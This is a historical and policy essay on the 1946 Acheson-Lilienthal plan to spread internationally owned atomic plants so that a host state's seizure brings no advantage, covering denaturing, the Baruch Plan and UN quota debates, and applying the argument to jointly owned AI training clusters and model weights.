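# Seizure of Internationally Owned Facilities by Host States and the Geographic Balancing Remedy

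## Shared facilities and the risk of seizure

A shared facility is a plant, stockpile or data center that is owned by an international body or a group of states and located in one state, the host state. Seizure means that the host state takes physical control of the facility against its owners' will. In the classic American treatment of the problem, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed that an international authority own every atomic plant that could contribute to a bomb. They accepted that the authority could not defend a plant against its host state, so they proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations so that no seizure would put the others at a disadvantage. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence, as researchers and governments discuss data centers that several states would own together.

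### How uranium becomes bomb material

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of very heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron splits a nucleus, more neutrons are released, and in the right material they go on to split other nuclei. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain this chain reaction. The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report considered control possible because of this, since nobody could have monitored the supply of a common rock or metal.

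Mined uranium will not explode because more than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, and a bomb needs the rarer, lighter uranium-235. The two are chemically almost identical, so a separation plant has to sort them by their slight difference in mass. The American separation plants, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were huge and used enormous amounts of power. A bomb can also use plutonium, which forms in a reactor (then called a "pile") when some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A chemical plant then extracts the plutonium. The United States did both steps at Hanford, in Washington State.

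Making a nuclear bomb requires obtaining uranium, producing enough uranium-235 or plutonium of the right quality from it, and building the weapon. The second step takes most of the money, labor and electricity. A government that seizes a working separation plant or plutonium reactor therefore has most of what it needs to make a bomb, though it still needs ore, weapon designers and somewhere to assemble the device.

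Barnard and colleagues hoped to widen that remaining gap by denaturing the material, or mixing it with something that spoils it as an explosive but not as reactor fuel. To get weapons out of a power reactor that burned denatured fuel, a government would have to shut the reactor down, clean the radioactive waste out of the fuel, remove the denaturant and build weapon plants. They guessed that this might take two or three years and yield a small number of bombs, so they were willing to let nations run such reactors themselves. But the fuel for a safe reactor has to come from a dangerous one. By their estimate, each kilowatt of safe atomic power required about one kilowatt from a dangerous plant, so any sizable atomic industry would put large dangerous plants on some country's territory.

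### The American monopoly and the consultants' plan

In early 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs, the stocks of bomb material, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Britain and Canada shared some of the raw materials and the theory. Few informed people expected this situation to last, and Barnard and colleagues estimated that it would change profoundly within five to twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its own device in 1949.

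The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, and the United States needed a proposal to bring to it. Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee, chaired by Under Secretary Dean Acheson, that included General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the bomb project. On 23 January the committee appointed a board of five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The other members were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, and three executives: Chester Barnard of New Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric. The board toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, worked almost full-time for more than seven weeks, and signed its report on 16 March. Byrnes published the report, usually known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*,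 as a basis for discussion and not as policy.

The Baruch Plan is separate from the consultants' proposals, though later accounts often conflate the two. In March 1946 President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the UN commission. According to Wu's (1972) study for the US Congress, *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch combined the consultants' proposals with his own views and presented the result at the commission's opening session on 14 June. His version put much more weight on penalties, and the talks ended in stalemate.

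The consultants' plan centered on an Atomic Development Authority, which would own the uranium mines, refineries, separation plants and plutonium reactors, and would be the only body to do research on atomic explosives. They preferred this to inspection of nationally owned plants because a reactor for power and a reactor for bombs are nearly the same machine, so an inspector would have to judge the owner's intentions. Inspection would also take many people, since a single separation plant might need 300 inspectors. If only the Authority may lawfully mine uranium or run such a reactor, a national mine is itself a violation, and nobody has to prove what it is for. The consultants also doubted that able people would choose a career in auditing, and thought an agency that built and ran facilities would stay better informed than any police force.

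International ownership protects rather well against secret diversion but much less against open seizure, because the Authority would have no territory of its own and would have to put its plants in host states.

### Chips, training and model weights

AI development also depends on a scarce and costly facility. An AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large set of numbers called model weights. Developers find these numbers by training, which means running huge quantities of text and other data through specialized chips that adjust the weights little by little until the model performs well. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes a great many chips working on one job, and a group of chips large enough for this is called a training cluster. Computing power is known as compute, and analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, after the H100, a widely used chip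 from the American company Nvidia.

Inference is running a finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. The difference between training and inference matters for where facilities should be located, because inference costs grow with the number of users in each country, whereas training is one large fixed cost however many people use the result. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) builds on this to argue that middle-sized countries should pool their compute. It projected that the leading training run would cost $0.5 billion in 2025 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the price of the leading cluster would rise from $3 billion to $20.6 billion over the same years.

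Training and inference also have different location needs. Inference works better near its users, who notice delay when they wait for an answer, while a training run can happen almost anywhere with enough electricity. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) makes this point about American companies that build abroad. A group of states could therefore bargain over the site of a training cluster much as the UN delegates might have bargained over a reactor. The line between the two activities has blurred somewhat, because AI developers now also use a good deal of inference in their own research, and a site that does this work is sensitive too.

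A host state that seized a cluster would obtain the chips and perhaps the model's weights, if the owners kept a usable copy there. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. The state might also obtain some algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that let a developer train a better model with the same compute, although some of that knowledge is held by staff who may have left the country by then.

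The atomic comparison is weaker here. An auditor can detect the removal of plutonium by weighing what is left in the vault, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the copy. Power supply differs too. The 1946 consultants expected the Authority's reactors to feed power into the host's grid, whereas a data center normally draws power from that grid or from generators on the host's land, and the host can cut off that power.

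### Shared clusters in 2026

As of early December 2026, no internationally owned cluster able to train a frontier model was publicly known. The closest equivalents are in Europe, where the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, a legal and funding body that brings together the European Union and participating countries, has procured 12 supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). One of them, JUPITER in Germany, has 24,000 chips of the kind used to train AI. The Council of the European Union expects the next generation of frontier models to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as there are in the most powerful of the EU's existing AI Factories, which are computing centers for AI developers.

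Larger sites, called "gigafactories", are planned but not yet running. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) widened the joint undertaking's mandate in January 2026, and the call for seven gigafactories opened in July (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026).

The newest candidate is the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), a public-private initiative backed by seven countries, which the Élysée announced on 2 December in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that it combines public computing time with 800 million euros of private commitments over five years. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, it should start work in the second quarter of 2027 with more than a billion euros of initial funding. EFAI has money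 and a promise of computing time, but it does not yet show what happens to a jointly owned frontier cluster. The existing European machines are not much of a test either. A German seizure of JUPITER is hard to imagine, but more because of the European Union than because of any feature of the computer.

Proposals for larger projects now specify where the facilities would be. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes putting half of the data centers in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI able to do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. In case the United States takes control of the data centers once such AI exists, switches would let leaders of every founding country shut them down. Planning for a US takeover means accepting the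 point made in 1946 that a host country might seize shared facilities on its territory.

### Seizure, theft, invasion and regulation

The international owner of a shared facility holds title to it through a treaty, a charter or perhaps a lease, but the host state controls the police, the army, the roads and the power lines. The 1946 consultants thought a United Nations guard might be desirable but wrote that "at most, it could be little more than a token". Later inventions have not changed this much, with the possible exception of remote shutdown, which can deny the host a working facility but cannot return the facility to its owners.

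Other things can go wrong at a site abroad, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for another.

| Event | Who acts | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seizure | The host state | The host takes physical control and the owners lose the site |
| Theft | Spies, hackers, insiders or criminals, whoever employs them | Weights, secrets, material or chips leave; the owners keep the site |
| Invasion | A third state | The invader takes the site along with the territory |
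| Regulation | The host state, through its law | The owners keep the site and must obey orders about it |

Seizure is hardest to distinguish from regulation. If a parliament nationalized a data center by statute and paid fair compensation, this would still be seizure in the sense used here, even if a local court approved, because the host would have taken control against the owners' will. An order to hand over data is regulation, even if the data are worth more than the building. Brookings points out that governments, including close allies, may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations. A host with such powers might get the model weights without entering the facility.

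Governments other than the host can also have legal authority over a site. Yi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States and concluded that building at home does not secure a country's digital sovereignty if a foreign company runs the facility, because the company's own government may have authority over it. An international owner that hired an American firm to operate a cluster in Japan, for example, would have to deal with both Japanese and American law. A host may well gain more from threatening to seize a facility than from seizing it. Brookings warns that once much of a country's AI work depends on sites abroad, the hosts gain leverage they could use in a diplomatic dispute, and that moving out would be expensive.

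Theft differs from seizure mainly in being secret. Instead of sending troops, a host government could have its intelligence service copy the weights and leave everything running. The owners may never find out, in which case the other states would have nothing to respond to. The 1946 remedy also makes theft easier, because every additional site and participating country gives thieves another way in. For this reason, Forethought lists the larger number of actors as a drawback of an international project.

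In an invasion, the owners and the host are normally on the same side, so the ordinary defenses of the host and its allies apply, though they may not be enough. An attacker may also prefer to destroy a site instead of seizing it. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East. The strikes cut off power and triggered fire suppression systems, whose water caused further damage, but nobody gained any chips. Iran's state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military operations. Brookings concludes that no agreement with a host can guarantee the physical safety of such a site, which is a separate problem from the host acting in bad faith.

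When a host state seizes a facility, the party that should protect it has taken it, so other nations must rely mostly on the consultants' remedy. The consultants aimed to make seizure pointless rather than impossible, by giving other nations similar plants within their own borders. Whether this works depends on how well the other nations' facilities match the seized one and how soon each side could put its own to use. In 1946 the comparison was between reactors, separation plants and stocks of metal. For AI it must also cover files that may already exist in several places, and some of the knowledge needed to use a cluster may be held off site.

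## The 1946 argument for spreading facilities

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that the choice of locations had to protect nations if the United Nations or its proposed Atomic Development Authority collapsed, or if any one nation suddenly seized the Authority's stockpiles, refineries, separation plants or reactors. In any of these cases, each plant would pass to the government that controlled the land around it. The report therefore sought to settle in advance how much each government could get.

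The consultants also saw a present danger. They believed that while the bomb plants stood only in the United States, other nations could seek security only by trusting American intentions or starting secret atomic programs. They wrote that nations that feared the United States would feel safer only as the Authority set up similar dangerous operations within those nations' borders. These American advisers were proposing to build plutonium plants in countries that distrusted the United States, partly so that those countries could make bombs if the United States ever took Hanford back from the Authority.

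### Five premises and a conclusion

The consultants did not number the steps of their reasoning, but it runs roughly like this:

1. The Authority cannot defend its plants against the host state's army, and a UN guard would be a token.
2. If a state seizes the plants and stockpiles on its territory, other states have similar plants and materials on theirs. The consultants called this "the real protection".
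3. Seizure is an immediate and unmistakable danger signal, which other states would read as a sign of warlike intent.
4. After a seizure, "a year or more" would pass before the seizing state could make enough bombs to have an important influence on a war.
5. Other states could use that time to respond, "alone or in concert".

They concluded that seizure would bring no immediate tactical advantage, and that none of the major powers need feel insecure.

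The argument needs both matching plants and the year's delay. If a seized plant yielded bombs within days, plants elsewhere would help little, because the seizing state could strike before any other state had made a bomb. If other states had no plants, a year might give them time to invade but not to make their own bombs. Acheson's committee, in the letter it sent to Byrnes with the report of Barnard and colleagues, seriously doubted that any nation other than Britain or Canada could arm itself from scratch within five years. A state that seized a working plant could save several of those years, so the delay alone would not make seizure pointless.

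The consultants published no calculation behind the "year or more" estimate. They noted in their introduction that security rules prevented them from publishing some of the facts they relied on. The estimate is also for making enough bombs to influence a war. A first bomb could come sooner, and a government that only wanted to frighten a neighbor might not need many.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* is vague about what the other states would do in the time between a seizure and the seizing state's first bombs. It mentions "all possible measures of defense" but accepts the prevailing view that no adequate military defense against atomic weapons existed, so the measures would have to start before the seizing state had its bombs. The chapter on the transition to international control is more explicit about the American response. The danger signals would give the United States time, "if we take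 over the available facilities, to prepare for atomic warfare". The United States would thus respond to a seizure by seizing plants itself. The Authority's plants would become national bomb factories, international control would end, and spreading the plants would ensure only that no state began the arms race far ahead.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101, says this scheme relied heavily on states being willing to go to war. The most threatened states would arm themselves from the Authority's plants in their region, and the rest would declare war on the violator. That goes a little further than the consultants, who mentioned "counter-actions" and left the choice open. But Baruch also worried about this reliance on war. He thought it too crude to let each state decide on war by itself, and wanted the nations to agree beforehand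 on a punishment for each kind of violation, from minor to the worst.

### Making a seized plant less useful

The consultants added some supporting measures, which they called "auxiliary devices", to lengthen the delay after a seizure. These measures do not make the countries' holdings more equal.

One safeguard in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was safer design. The Authority could consider ease of control when choosing how to separate uranium. The power reactors that nations would run under license should have no place to insert uranium or thorium, since both can turn into bomb material in a reactor. Builders might use iron or lead for the structure and make it impossible to remove, so that an operator could not replace it with uranium. The report offered much less for the Authority's own production reactors, whose purpose was to make plutonium. It asked only that their design minimize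 the danger.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also recommended that the Authority keep stockpiles as small as sensible economics and engineering allowed. Finished bomb material is the most valuable thing a host could seize, because the host would not need the plants to make it. But the report also said the Authority would have to stockpile appreciable amounts of fuel before the safer power reactors could run. A successful power industry would need large stocks, and denaturing was supposed to keep them from being dangerous.

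### What scientists later concluded about denaturing

The denaturant is always another isotope of the same element, a form whose atoms have a different mass. For uranium-235 it is ordinary uranium-238. For plutonium-239, the isotope best suited to bombs, it is mainly plutonium-240, which builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. To get the pure material back, a government needs a separation plant.

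Secrecy kept the consultants from explaining this in public. Time magazine called their short passage on denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report and added that only a handful of insiders knew how it worked. Public discussion soon gave the idea more weight than the scientists thought it deserved. On 9 April 1946, twelve days after releasing the report, the State Department published a statement by twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas from the board of consultants. Later editions of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* include the statement. The scientists estimated that building separation plants and processing enough denatured material for a significant number of bombs would take one to three years. If the plants already existed, significant production would be only "some months" away. Unless there was reasonable assurance that no such plants existed, the scientists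 thought it unwise to count on denaturing for a delay of as much as a year. They added that some denatured material could still explode, though with much less force. In June, Baruch told the UN commission that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure.

The point about existing plants is a problem for the consultants' scheme, which would have put separation plants in several countries. A host that seized one of these plants along with a store of denatured uranium would have the equipment to undo the denaturing. The Authority could have lowered this risk by keeping separation plants and uranium stocks in different countries, but giving each country similar facilities to maintain a balance would tend to put both in the same country.

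Plutonium turned out worse, because virtually any mixture of its isotopes can make a bomb, according to the US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997). Some isotopes do make the material harder to use. Plutonium-240 gives off stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early, so the bomb blows itself apart before releasing most of its energy. Plutonium-238 produces heat, and americium-241, which forms as the material ages, exposes workers to more radiation. But even if the reaction starts at the worst possible moment, a simple first-generation bomb would still yield one or a few kilotons. A one-kiloton bomb has about a third of the destructive radius of the Hiroshima bomb. An advanced weapons state could use reactor-grade plutonium to make bombs that perform about as well as those made from weapons-grade plutonium.

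There is also limited test evidence. The United States exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in Nevada in 1962, and the US Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* gives the yield as less than 20 kilotons. Jones (2013), in *1962 Nuclear Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, notes that the government has released only a few facts about the test, including that Britain supplied the plutonium, and that the details have caused more controversy than almost anything else in the debate. The case against relying on denatured plutonium does not depend on the test, because a bomb whose chain reaction starts early still has a minimum yield. Still, the consultants had some basis for saying the material is worse. The Department of Energy notes that every state that has built plutonium weapons chose to make the purer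 grade, and that in the 1980s the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to upgrade reactor-grade plutonium.

The case for denatured uranium has held up better. Ordinary power reactors run on uranium with less than 5 percent uranium-235, and nobody can make a bomb from that without enriching it further. The current dispute is over high-assay low-enriched uranium, a fuel for some planned small reactors that contains between 10 and 20 percent uranium-235. In June 2024 five specialists argued in *Science* that this fuel could be used directly in a weapon (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel*, 2024). Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the argument unconvincing and objected that lowering the civilian limit to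 10 or 12 percent would significantly harm nuclear technology. In January 2025 the US nuclear security agency announced plans for a National Academies study of the risks (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability*, 2025).

All of this weakens the premise that a state would benefit only slowly from seizure. It does not affect the premise about matching plants, because if denaturing fails, it fails for every country's stocks. But a shorter delay favors whichever state moves first and leaves the others less time to convert their own stocks.

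### Writing locations into the charter

The consultants thought the charter, the treaty that would create the Authority, would probably have to include a systematic plan for the location of its property and operations, rather than leaving locations to the Authority's managers. They did not explain why, but presumably it was because the plan is supposed to work if the Authority fails, and a staff under pressure from a powerful member might gradually abandon it years before that.

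Production plants, the dangerous type of facility, would go where the balance between countries required. They would also supply power, so countries short of coal or hydropower would want them, but the consultants held that the "decisive consideration" had to be strategic. A country would have no say over whether the balance gave it a plant of a certain size, but it could choose the site to suit its own economic and social needs. The Authority might hand over electricity at the power station or just deliver steam, and the host would decide how to use it.

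The consultants suggested treating power reactors that burned denatured fuel as ordinary commercial projects, with interested nations bidding for them. Countries with expensive energy would bid more than those with plenty of water power, coal or oil. This made sense only if the reactors did not matter strategically. Once denatured plutonium counts as bomb material, a large share of the world's usable plutonium could be in nationally run reactors in the countries that had bid the most.

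Raw materials needed a different approach because the Authority could not choose where uranium deposits lay. It could choose where to store the output and, when it did not need every mine, which ones to work. The consultants asked how to keep stockpiles from becoming too large in one nation and too small in another, and said they believed practical answers could be found. They did not give a ratio, name the countries, or say how many plants each should have. Until the Authority built plants abroad, the working plants would stay in the United States, which would keep its advantage if the plan broke down.

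The consultants insisted that the line between dangerous and safe activities would move as knowledge grew, and they wanted the charter to include a way to reclassify activities. This is in some tension with a location plan fixed by treaty. If a reactor type moved from safe to dangerous, every reactor of that type would count in the balance, and the Authority would have to relocate plants that nations had already built or accept an unbalanced distribution. The denaturing episode shows how quickly this could happen, since the first public correction came within two weeks of publication.

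### A test for strategic balance

The consultants' standard was that a seizure need not place other nations at a disadvantage. To apply it one has to compare two totals. On one side is everything the seizing state would hold afterwards, meaning the shared facilities on its soil plus whatever capacity it already owned. On the other side is what its likely opponents would hold, counted the same way, on the assumption that they take over the shared facilities in their own countries. If S stands for shared capacity on a side's territory and N for its own national capacity, the balance holds when

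S(seizing side) + N(seizing side) ≤ S(opponents) + N(opponents)

This has to be true for every state and every bloc of states that might act together. Countries that would stay out of the quarrel count for neither side.

Suppose the Authority has 100 units of capacity, in four sites of 25 in four countries.

| Case | Seizing side | Opponents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One host seizes its site | 25 | 75 |
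| Two allied hosts seize theirs | 50 | 50 |
| One host that has 40 units of its own | 65 | 75 |
| The same host, while another host stays neutral | 65 | 50 |
| The same host, with another host as its ally | 90 | 50 |

The first case passes easily. The second barely passes, because the two sides have equal capacity but the allies have a head start. The case where the host has 40 units of its own passes only if all the other three oppose the host.

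Adding sites helps against small groups of allied hosts. With ten sites of 10 units each, two allied hosts would hold 20 units against 80. But if all ten hosts belonged to two rival blocs of five, each bloc would hold 50 units, and dividing the sites further would change nothing, because the balance depends on the number of independent sides.

Equal shares also balance countries poorly when they start out unequal. Moving the shared site of the host with 40 units of its own to the other three countries would leave it with 40 units against their 100, instead of 65 against 75, which is far better for them. But no location plan works if one country's own program is large enough. A country with 150 units of its own would have more than the other three even if all 100 shared units were on their soil, unless they had large programs too.

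The consultants' two main ideas, international ownership and strategic location, depend on each other. Under their plan no nation could lawfully own a dangerous plant, so N was zero for every nation apart from any secret program, and the Authority could set the balance just by choosing sites. With AI, private companies and national governments already hold nearly all the relevant capacity, and all of that counts toward N. The first shared training clusters would be small additions to the existing distribution, so a group of states could spread them evenly and still fail the test badly.

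A single count of "units" also leaves out some differences. A state with plenty of ore and no reactor or separation plant has nothing it can use. The consultants list stockpiles, refineries, separation plants and reactors of all types among the things the location plan should cover, so the comparison has to work at each stage. A stock is available on the first day, while a plant produces over months, so two sides that are equal in plants may be very unequal in the month after a seizure. Someone applying the test to AI would likewise have to count chips, electricity and trained staff separately, because a shortage of any of them can idle the rest.

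### The assumptions behind the argument

The argument holds only if nobody can copy the assets, the payoff is slow, the seizure is visible, and opponents are willing to respond.

The consultants never stated the assumption that seized assets cannot be copied, because metal and machinery obviously met it. If a host seizes 25 of 100 units, it has no more than 25 and the other countries still have 75. The consultants divided the American monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities, and applied the balance only to the facilities. Knowledge could not upset the balance because everybody would have it, and when the plan was fully running there would "no longer be secrets about atomic energy". Model weights are not scarce like plutonium, and most proposals for frontier projects would not make them open to everybody. A host that seized one of four sites might therefore gain a complete copy of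 the model.

The year's delay before a seized plant became useful for weapons depended on the technology of 1946 and on the Authority keeping stocks small and denatured. If those practices slipped, the delay would shrink even though the plants stayed in the same places. A data center already running AI models may be useful to a new controller much sooner, if its owners cannot shut it down.

A seizure would be visible partly because national plants were banned, so other governments would not have to argue about motives. The consultants attached great importance to public opinion and wanted signals that were "clear, simple, and vivid". Troops at the gate of a reactor would be such a signal. But a host that tightened its control in stages, first with a safety inspection, then with limits on foreign staff, then with an emergency order, might never give other governments a clear moment to react.

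Of the argument's assumptions, location does least to secure the willingness of other countries to respond to a seizure. Having plants gives those countries the means to respond, but their governments would still have to break up the Authority themselves, use its plants to make bombs or go to war, perhaps over a plant on another continent. In the example with four equal sites, the margin of 75 to 25 exists only if all three other hosts respond. If two of them wait, the third has 25 units against the seizing state's 25, and starts later.

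## Quotas and locations in the United Nations talks

The UN commission that received the American proposals had twelve members, the eleven states then on the Security Council plus Canada, and it decided by majority vote. In his opening speech to it in June 1946, Baruch spent two sentences on the location of plants, saying that the Authority's dangerous activities should be spread throughout the world and that stockpiles should not be centralized. He did not say how evenly to spread the activities or why. He spent far longer on punishment, which he placed at the heart of the security system.

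### Punishing a seizure

Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five violations: illegally possessing or using a bomb, illegally holding or separating bomb material, seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed, willfully interfering with the Authority's work, and running a dangerous project without the Authority's license. Because the seizure clause covered licensed plants, a government that took over a reactor from one of its own companies might also have been guilty.

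The consultants wanted to reduce what a host would gain from a seizure by making sure its rivals held as much, while Baruch wanted to increase what it would lose by punishing it. Balance does not depend on a verdict, and the plants in other countries would still be there even if the United Nations collapsed the day after a seizure. Punishment requires somebody to establish the facts, a body with authority to decide, and governments willing to act against a country that may soon have bombs. However, a treaty could also set penalties for offenses that balance does not address, such as turning inspectors away without seizing a plant.

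Baruch also told the delegates that a country starting from nothing might need several years to produce a bomb, but that once the Authority had built plants in several countries, a state that seized one might have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. He added that presumably no nation would start a war with only one bomb. The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff had estimated in early 1946 that a great power starting from scratch would need five to seven years with foreign help and 15 to 20 without it. The Soviet Union, which already had a program under way, tested a device less than four years later. A seized plant would save a government years by any of these figures, so spreading the plants among countries would both remove the advantage of seizure and shorten the warning of an atomic attack.

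Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if all five permanent members agreed, so any of them could veto action against itself. Baruch asked for an exception to the veto for atomic violations only. The Joint Chiefs had already concluded that sanctions were vital and that the veto would probably prevent the United Nations from applying them. They expected the other nations to consult and agree among themselves, and wrote that by then the UN system would have broken down.

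The delegates never agreed on an exception to the veto. A letter at the front of the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) lists the points on which its drafting committee remained divided. These included a Mexican amendment that would have denied every government a veto over the control body's work, and a passage under which no willful violator could escape the consequences "by veto or otherwise". The Soviet delegate took no part in discussing the draft.

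New Zealand's delegate, Thorn, suggested a way around the problem in October 1948, according to the United Nations' *Hundred and Forty-Eighth Meeting* (1948), the minutes of a General Assembly committee. The control agency would handle technical enforcement. Only the Security Council would impose major penalties, if every party to the treaty, including the permanent members, agreed beforehand to accept a set majority vote without a veto. Thorn also noted that the Charter's right of self-defense would still apply in any case. Self-defense needs no vote, but relying on it leads back to the consultants' position, where each government decides for itself whether to fight and the location of the plants helps determine what it can fight with.

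Abolishing the veto would have changed who could authorize a punishment, but punishing the United States or the Soviet Union in a serious case would still have meant a war between great powers.

### What the quotas would divide

The commission sent the Security Council reports in December 1946, September 1947 and May 1948. In the 1946 report, as quoted by Wu, the commission proposed to reduce the danger of seizure through accounting, inspection, supervision, management and licensing. None of these measures would stop an army from seizing a plant. The commission also decided that the Authority (the UN texts call it "the agency") did not have to own mines or ore still in the ground. That made quotas more important, because without an owner's power to close a mine when a country was producing too much, the Authority would need a rule limiting the mine's output.

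The 1947 report returned to the idea of balance. The majority of the commission now wanted the Authority to own source materials, nuclear fuel and dangerous plants as a trustee for all the signatory states. The treaty would set principles for distributing production plants and weapons-usable stockpiles among countries. The Authority could not make policy on this distribution, because the delegates held that such decisions affected world security. It would also need a government's agreement on where to put a plant within that country.

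The 1946 consultants gave no reason for writing locations into the charter. The clearest explanation available is that if the staff could choose where to build, an administrative decision could shift military power from one country to another, and the losing country could do little except leave. Fixing the locations in the charter would prevent this, but it would also make the shares hard to change, since any later change would presumably need the signatories' consent.

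Wu gives two versions of the distribution rule. Under the first, no location would have a greater share of the materials than another. Under the second, the plants and stockpiles would be spread "to minimize the possibility that seizure could provide an aggressor with a military advantage". The second version is looser than the consultants' standard, because a minimized risk can still be substantial.

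The two versions could also lead to very different maps. Suppose each of the commission's twelve members had received one plant of equal size. When the commission adopted the 1947 report, the Soviet Union voted against it and Poland abstained, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947). If those two countries had formed one side and the other ten members the other, their side would have had two plants and the other side ten. The Soviet Union would still have had good reason to fear a Western seizure, even though no country had more plants than another. Dividing the plants equally between the two sides would have given the Soviet Union and Poland three each and the other ten countries six in total, which Brazil or Australia might not have considered equitable.

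Anyone who proposed numbers would have had to name the countries he expected to be enemies. That was awkward in a treaty that all those countries were supposed to sign, and it may be one reason the majority stopped at principles.

The delegates seem to have argued most about ore. In the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949), which also covers the committee debates printed with the reports, the main entry for quotas lists 28 pages from the 1947 volume, three from 1948 and none from 1946. Delegates from eight countries spoke on quotas for mining. The entry for nuclear fuel, which a seizing state would want much more than ore, lists only two pages on quotas. Page counts don't measure the weight of a discussion, but these suggest that the commission worked hardest on the asset that would be least useful to a host state in the first months after a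 seizure.

Opponents of the majority plan argued that quotas could replace international ownership altogether, according to an account of the Assembly debates held by the National Library of New Zealand. The quotas would share raw materials and atomic fuel equitably among countries. The commission's index lists a convention on quotas among the treaties that the Soviet Union proposed. Under such a scheme, nations would keep their own plants and the treaty would limit how much each could have, so there would be no shared facility to seize. But a country could exceed its quota in secret, and other countries would have to rely on inspection to find out. The consultants had hoped to avoid that reliance by having the Authority own the plants.

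### The years before balance

Agreed quotas would have described only the end of a process that began with the working plants in the United States. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the Americans would have to transfer or give up every physical part of their monopoly, from ore supplies to the laboratory at Los Alamos. The consultants left most of the timing to negotiation. They thought the order of the steps might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it could work. The Authority did, however, have to gain control of raw materials first.

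The consultants then reassured their American readers that the plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, so that if the plan broke down "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The State Department published this assurance, so Soviet officials could also read it.

Suppose the United States has 100 units of capacity, no other country has any, and the Authority builds plants of 25 units each abroad. The imbalance would last until the Authority had finished four plants. If the treaty broke down after one, two or three, the United States would be ahead by 100 to 25, 100 to 50 or 100 to 75. The Authority could reach balance with two new plants if it closed 25 American units each time it opened 25 abroad. But then the United States would be shutting working plants while it was still unsure whether other countries were keeping the treaty.

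The order of the steps also favored the Americans. The Authority could not control raw materials without surveying other countries, so the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign surveyors near the beginning and wait for its plants. Baruch had said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once an adequate control system was working effectively and punishments were in place.

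The Soviet draft convention of June 1946, as the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko described it in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), would have required states to destroy all their atomic weapons within three months of its entry into force. They would have had six months to pass laws punishing violators. Only the United States had atomic weapons, so it would have borne the risk of giving them up before any international body could check what other states were doing.

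The American position had changed somewhat by November 1949, two months after President Truman announced the Soviet test. The American delegate, Hickerson, told the Assembly that the plan would treat all countries exactly alike and that nuclear fuel would be removed from American and Soviet weapons at the same time, according to the UN General Assembly's *Two Hundred and Fifty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1949). This answered the complaint about bombs but did not specify when plants would be equal. The UN commission, where the Soviet Union usually lost the vote, would have declared when one stage ended and the next began.

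States that wanted to balance compute by treaty would face the same problem. If a few countries already have most of the large training clusters, they stay ahead until shared clusters elsewhere are running, unless they agree to switch off some of their own.

### Soviet objections and Western replies

Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". Wu quotes him as saying that it would lead the control body to interfere in states' internal affairs. The account held by the National Library of New Zealand also records the objections that the control body could paralyze a country's development and that its inspectors would obtain, for themselves and for the American general staff, a complete map of military targets in the Soviet Union.

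The military objection is the strongest of these in terms of strategic balance. The Soviet Union was a closed country, and the secrecy of its industrial locations helped defend it against American bombers. Joining the plan would have weakened that defense, whereas the United States had much less to lose. Hickerson said in reproach that every American gasoline station gave road maps to anyone who asked, but this also supports the Soviet point that open access would weaken the two sides unequally.

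In October 1946, Baruch answered concerns about sovereignty by saying that every treaty somewhat reduces a nation's freedom and that nations accept this by choice. By 1948, the majority of the commission acknowledged that its plan affected traditional sovereignty and said that it saw no alternative.

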